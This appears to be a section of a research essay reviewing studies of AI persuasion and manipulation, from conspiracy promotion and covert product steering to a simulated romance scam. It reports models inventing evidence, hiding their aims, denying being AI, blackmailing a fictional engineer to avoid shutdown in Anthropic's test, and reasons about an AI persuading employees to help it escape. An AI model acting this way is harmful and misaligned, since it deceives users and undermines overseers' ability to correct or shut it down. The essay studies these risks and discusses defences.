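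An AI that argues for a false conspiracy theory, and is allowed to invent evidence, is a clearer case of trickery. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of these theories false. Each person rated their belief from 0 to 100, discussed the theory with an AI that argued for or against it, and rated their belief again.

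In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference could be due to chance. Arguing against the theory produced more large changes, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the AI argued for it. But people thought the AI promoting the theory made better arguments and gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after they talked to it.

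Restoring the safeguards made almost no difference. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and raised belief by 11.9 points. One person started out 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. On average, such corrections left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

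The researchers next told GPT-4o to use only accurate information. When it was promoting conspiracies, false claims fell from 23% of the total to 6%, and its effect fell to 4.6 points. Its ability to argue against conspiracies hardly changed. Part of the drop in effect came from conversations in which it gave up promoting the theory, often because the facts led it to argue the other way. When it kept trying, it retained 64% of the ordinary version's effect.

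A chatbot can manipulate people by what philosophers call paltering, which is using true statements to mislead. For example, it could truthfully say that the CIA once drugged people without their knowledge, and leave the listener to draw a conclusion about vaccines. Checking each sentence would find nothing false, so a high accuracy score doesn't rule out manipulation.

More recent models had larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. The model with the smallest share of false claims thus had the largest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign here that making more false claims makes a model more persuasive.

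People were more careful about what they would say in public. After these conversations, they were only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in favour of the conspiracy on social media. Conversations that argued against it had a much larger effect on what they said they would post.

These experiments support premise 4 fairly strongly. The same models could increase people's belief in a falsehood about as much as they could reduce it, so what they have learned about persuasion also works for false claims. However, the participants had all chosen theories they were unsure about, and a firm sceptic would presumably be harder to convince.

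### Steering people who don't notice

The conspiracy experiments involved open argument for a false conclusion. A salesman's influence can be less visible, because he can recommend something decent while hiding why he chose it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so these were no better suited to the reader than the others.

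When people used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, about what random choice would give. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no clear differences between them.

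Of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot, 22% noticed any bias. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, the share who chose one fell to 55.5%, but that drop could be due to chance. When they instead told the chatbot to hide its aim, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only about 15% noticed bias. On a stricter score that also reflected whether people could name the promoted books, detection fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

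Hiding the aim therefore reduced the chatbot's success by about a third, although it still did far better than the search engine. Detection may have dropped partly because there was less persuasion to detect.

Outright fabrication was rare. The chatbots praised sponsored books extravagantly and explained why they would suit the reader. They also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. Downplaying the other books correlated more strongly with success than praising the sponsored ones, though the researchers didn't vary these tactics independently. A flat description is hard to call a lie, but it still gives readers a faulty belief if it leads them to think a book is dull when the chatbot had no reason to think so.

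It is unclear whether this harmed anyone. The researchers offered people a dollar in place of their book, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. Once people learned which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer kept them. The philosopher Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that typically works against the person's interests. By that definition, steering someone towards an equally good novel might not be manipulation, but using the same technique to influence their choice of pension fund very likely would be.

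### Winning someone's trust and using it

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by interviewing 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff found targets and built their trust over weeks of messages. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

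The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The AI sent short messages, with delays and occasional typos, and could restart a conversation after a long silence. Both partners followed agendas based on real scammers' playbooks, though the relationships had to stay platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

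The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% installed the app it recommended, while 18% installed the one their human partner recommended. They sent the AI 70–80% of all their messages. One called it a very good listener, and another said talking to it was "almost addictive". When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted this. In separate tests, models from three companies followed an instruction to pose as human and denied being AI every time the researchers asked.

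Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Hinton's picture of AI manipulating people better than people can, but it was small. Twenty-two volunteers finished and ten others dropped out, and the difference in installations amounts to about six people. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the AI partner recommended a productivity tool, which may simply have been more appealing.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not professional scammers. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice and are often desperate. Insiders told them that the final stage, when the victim hands over the money, was too important to leave to software. So we still don't know whether AI is better than a skilled human manipulator. Its advantage over a novice may come largely from being attentive at any hour, which is hard for a person handling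 several chats at once.

### Having the skill and using it

In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to manipulate people or gave it a hidden goal. This tests whether a model can manipulate people, but not whether it will. For example, when researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth recent model in the conspiracy experiments, to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried in only 21% of conversations. Usually it argued against the theory instead, and people's belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. That drop shows the model is persuasive, and nothing suggests it would have been bad at promoting conspiracies if it had agreed to.

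For someone worried about fraud, a model's willingness to follow bad instructions matters most. Hinton is also worried about an AI that manipulates people for its own purposes, such as avoiding shutdown. In a July 2025 interview that appears in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said a language model had decided to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He said nobody had trained it to do that, and that it had learned to do so "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet".

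The blackmail took place in a test run by Anthropic, in which the company and its engineers were fictional. According to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and the models preferred ethical methods when they had them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no similar case outside tests. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who later said that the exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough to make policymakers take the risk seriously.

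Anthropic has since investigated why its models did this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was what post-training had left out. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model acted as an agent that could use tools. Without training for that situation, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. According to the paper, these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

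When researchers gave a model additional training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it had learned safe behavior as part of the character called Claude.

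Explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped more than demonstrating it alone. Across three tests of this kind, training on examples in which an AI resisted temptation lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also included the AI's ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. In an announcement quoted on the link blog skybrian, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

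On the developer's account, Hinton was broadly right about the source. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. This is evidence of what the model was inclined to do, but little evidence of how skilful it was. The engineer was fictional, so the test couldn't show whether a real one would have given in.

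Blackmail is also closer to coercion than to manipulation. It works by threatening the victim with serious harm for refusing, and a blackmailer who has a damaging secret needs little insight into the victim. A model could learn from a single thriller that threats of exposure sometimes work, but it would have to learn much more to get someone to trust it for a month.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an Anthropic model had deceived real people unprompted. According to Egan, the same model also tried to plant malicious code.

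Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence of how a model will behave after release. When Anthropic wrote about cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it said its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. A developer can measure how well a model persuades people by asking it to try. Finding out whether it will manipulate them unasked is harder, because the developer has to create a situation in which it would do so, without knowing in advance what that situation is.

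## How far people can be moved at all

Some sceptics think the real limit on AI manipulation is that people hardly ever change their minds, so even a perfect persuader would achieve little. In their view, a model would meet the same resistance as human persuaders, however much it learned from human text.

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, AI shifted people's stated opinions on policy by about 13 points out of 100. But most of those people had little at stake, and resistance matters most when someone has a lot to lose.

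### Why people should be hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued for years that people are much less gullible than they seem. He explained why in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about a year after ChatGPT's release. He started with animal signals, arguing that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listening harmed animals, they would evolve to stop. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs, which signals that they would be hard to catch. The dogs can rely on this signal because a lame gazelle can't do it.

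People take in far more information from one another than chimpanzees do. Mercier infers that we must be good at judging whom and what to believe, or listening so much would have done us more harm than good. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews experiments in which people compared messages with what they already knew, considered whether the source was competent and well-meaning, and assessed the arguments. Because people can keep their existing opinion when a message fails these checks, Mercier thinks we reject true information more often than we accept false information.

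Mercier's argument is about averages, though, so listening can be good for people in general and still ruin some of them. The gazelle example also depends on a signal that is hard to fake. A clear, well-informed explanation of a disease used to be decent evidence that its writer knew some medicine, but a language model can now write one that promotes a treatment that doesn't work. People might eventually start discounting fluent writing, but there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

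Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, suggested that modern persuasion might exploit our instincts the way junk food does. Mercier replied that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they should. But the comparison can also support Wiblin's suggestion, because a small daily excess is enough to make someone very overweight after some years.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people resist new ideas by default, but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested deception can work. Fraud may work partly because people are wary of requests that look harmful to them, and a competent swindler makes requests that look harmless. Someone who sends her savings to a fake investment fund, for example, believes she is looking after her interests.

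### What advertising achieves

If Mercier is right, even expensive professional persuasion should have small effects, and political advertising does. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people in a representative sample to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

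Coppock and colleagues found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in swing states and elsewhere, although campaigners often assume that the right advertisement would do much more with the right audience. The largest estimated effect in the intended direction was 0.432 points, according to *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, and another estimate was nearly 0.5 points in the opposite direction. With 59 imprecise estimates, a few will look large by chance. However, one of the researchers' four statistical tests found more variation than chance would explain, so the advertisements may not have worked equally well on everyone.

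Experiments in real campaigns also show little persuasion. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, review them in *Don't Panic Yet*. Across 40 field experiments, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share. Commercial advertising is weak too. Spending 1% more on it typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

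Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects this small could still decide a close election. Advertising is also a poor guide to what a conversation can do. The 0.049 points would be about 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly a tenth of what AI achieved in 14 minutes of discussion. Part of that gap must come from the subject, since most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump and few British people have them about rail policy, but an advertisement also can't answer an objection.

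### Why sceptics expect little from AI

Simon and Altay argue that attention is the scarce resource in persuasion. There is already far more political material online than anyone will read, so AI that produces more or better material changes little. Mercier made the same point about an AI that could write a more persuasive book than any human: "five people are going to read the book", and they would probably have strong views already.

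In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon applied this to the large experiments on AI conversation, in which researchers paid people to take part. Simon expects that people outside a study will avoid or dismiss an AI they disagree with, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they distrust.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon swing elections. They matter less to Hinton's worry that an AI could talk people out of switching it off, because the people in charge of a system can't ignore it.

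Mercier also conceded in the interview that the philosopher Peter Singer would be "way more persuasive" if he could talk to each of his readers and answer their objections, but he couldn't see how anyone would do this on a large scale. Chatbots can now answer the objections of anyone willing to talk to them.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that participants in tests of AI persuasion usually lose little or nothing by being persuaded. AI has since outperformed trained humans at changing opinions about policy and at persuading people to donate from a £1 bonus, but neither result seriously tests the prediction because the participants had little to lose.

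### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

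The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Anyone who wanted to sign then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed all these steps.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of 50p to £4. The effects on signing matched or exceeded those in many earlier experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing.

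But how much an approach changed people's opinions barely predicted how much it increased signing. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. Telling the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet it produced the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones increased it by 20.6. Letting the model mix all the strategies produced the largest increase, 23.7 points.

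Opinions and actions could still be related. With only 15 and eight conditions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. But the result does mean that the number of claims an AI makes in a conversation, which seemed to explain its lead over the debaters, may be a poor guide to whether it can get people to act.

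Opinions changed most among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased most among those who did. The AI was largely getting people to do something they were already inclined to do. That fits Mercier's view that it is hard to influence people against their inclinations. It also suggests that a manipulator can avoid this difficulty by looking for people who already lean the way the manipulator wants.

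Signing a petition takes a minute or two and costs nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to more serious decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

### One susceptible person

To succeed, a swindler needs to persuade far fewer people than an election campaign does. If one person in 10,000 falls for a message, sending it to a million people produces 100 victims while hardly changing the average person's behaviour.

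Averages can hide such people. The 0.049-point effect of campaign advertisements could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that about one person in 80 went from the bottom of the scale to the top and nobody else moved. The second is unlikely for an advertisement, but comparing Democrats with Republicans wouldn't rule it out if both groups had a few such people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but mobilised particular subgroups.

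Some evidence suggests that AI has unusually large effects on a minority of people. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 7% of people moved at least 40 points when GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to pick out the 2% of users who would reward harmful advice, although those users were simulated.

Different people may also be susceptible to different persuaders. Someone who would laugh at a cult leader might trust a kindly doctor. A human manipulator can usually play only a few of these roles convincingly. If an AI could play all of them, and work out which one to use on each person, it might persuade most people without being better than the best human in any single role. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

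Hinton's shutdown scenario also requires the AI to persuade only a few people. Suppose 100 employees could each help an AI escape, and 1% of employees would agree if it asked. The chance that at least one of the 100 agrees is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the AI needs two of them to agree, the chance is still about 26%.

However, employees who refuse can warn the others. Suppose the AI approaches them one at a time, one in ten of those who refuse reports it, and a single report ends the attempt. The chance that it succeeds before anyone reports it is then

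0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

A company could therefore gain a lot by encouraging staff to report such approaches, even if it couldn't make any of them harder to persuade. The AI would do much better if it could tell in advance who was likely to agree. The models Shen and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how individuals would respond, but they based their predictions on only a short conversation.

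No experiment has tested the most important version of this reply, that AI can find, among many real people, the few who would seriously harm themselves or others. Such an experiment would be hard to run ethically.

### Repeated contact and trust

Most of AI's effect on opinions faded within months, but that was after a single conversation. Repeated conversations might make up for the fading, though evidence from advertising offers little support for this. *Don't Panic Yet* describes a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months and had minimal effects.

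In laboratory experiments, people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before. Simon and Altay point out that this effect disappears when people don't trust the source. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans came to believe them more and Democrats less. Repetition seems to help a persuader whom people already trust.

Mercier thinks trust and repeated conversation can change people's views a great deal. Many people have changed their minds about gay marriage over the past 40 years, and he attributes this partly to years of discussion with friends, relatives and colleagues, though he admits nobody really knows why it happened. A chatbot that someone talks to every day could come to play a similar role.

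The user of such a chatbot could also check its record. Mercier expects people to notice when a source misleads them, and the quiz takers who resisted Claude's wrong answers did follow its later advice less often. But a manipulator could give honest, useful advice for years and deceive someone only once, when it mattered, so the user would have no earlier deception to notice.

No experiment has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up over months. The closest was the simulated romance scam, which lasted a week and had 22 volunteers. If each conversation only restores the effect that has faded since the last one, daily contact would keep someone persuaded without moving them any further. If the effects accumulate, repeated contact could move people much further than one-off experiments suggest.

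### Advice people ask for

Someone who asks for advice is already paying attention to the adviser and has less reason to suspect a sales pitch. Much of Simon and Altay's argument therefore doesn't apply. They cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, and 27% trusted it for that, but they expect trust to grow as models become more accurate. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can change their views.

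Mercier thinks that marketing for quack medicine may influence which treatment people choose, but doesn't create the wish for treatment, which exists in every culture. An adviser could similarly have a great deal of power over how people pursue what they already want, but little over what they want. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, people had already decided to choose a book, and the persuasive chatbot steered far more of them to sponsored titles than the search engine did.

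That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being asked, because the chatbot could also argue for its recommendations. A better test would present the same AI-written argument to some people as an advertisement and to others as the answer to their own question. No published experiment seems to have done this.

People can also judge some advice by its results, though this can take anywhere from an evening, for a restaurant recommendation, to 30 years, for pension advice.

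### The adult, the child and the sweets

Hinton expects a much bigger gap between persuader and audience than any experiment has tested. He told a conference in Las Vegas that AI could control people as easily as an adult gets a three-year-old to do something by promising sweets (Shibu, 2025).

Parents might question the word "easily", since a three-year-old who will do a lot for sweets may still refuse to go to sleep, and the parents' greater intelligence doesn't help much. Promising sweets is also a trade, which takes little insight into the child. It works so well because the child doesn't know what adults know, wants the sweets now, depends on adults for nearly everything, and has nobody else to ask. An adult dealing with a far more capable AI would share some of these weaknesses.

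Ignorance is the clearest case. A person could be as unable to check an AI's reasoning about a new drug as a child is to check a claim about tooth decay. Even with today's models, people in the contests with debaters could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Training on human text matters here because it gives a model both the facts and a good idea of which facts people don't know.

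But ignorant people can still protect themselves with rules. Parents teach children not to take sweets from strangers, and the rule works without the child having to outwit anyone. A bank relies on the same idea when it requires two signatures for a large transfer. Such rules can fail if a persuader talks people into making an exception.

Most adults are more patient than a three-year-old, and a more capable AI wouldn't change that. But it could invent a deadline, as swindlers do, and human writing contains plenty of examples to learn from. Companies and governments can respond by requiring a delay before any irreversible decision. AI's effect on opinions fades, so waiting should help, but nobody has worked out how long the delay should be.

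Dependence has much less to do with what a model has read. Unlike a child with a parent, people can still stop using a chatbot, but they could lose that power by handing over work that nobody else remembers how to do. Hinton's proposed remedy seems to assume that they will. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because "you can't fire your mother".

That remedy also complicates his comparison. At the same conference, Hinton said the only example we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The baby controls her by crying, without understanding her, because she cares what happens to it. So control depends on what each side wants as well as on which is more intelligent.

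A child alone with an adult also has nobody to consult. Adults can ask a friend, a lawyer or an AI from a different company, and this can undo a good deal of persuasion, as the corrective conversations in the conspiracy experiments did. Swindlers tell victims to keep a secret to prevent such conversations, and a model could learn that trick from many court reports. But it would be much easier to isolate someone who already took every question to the same AI, and whose friends and lawyer did too.
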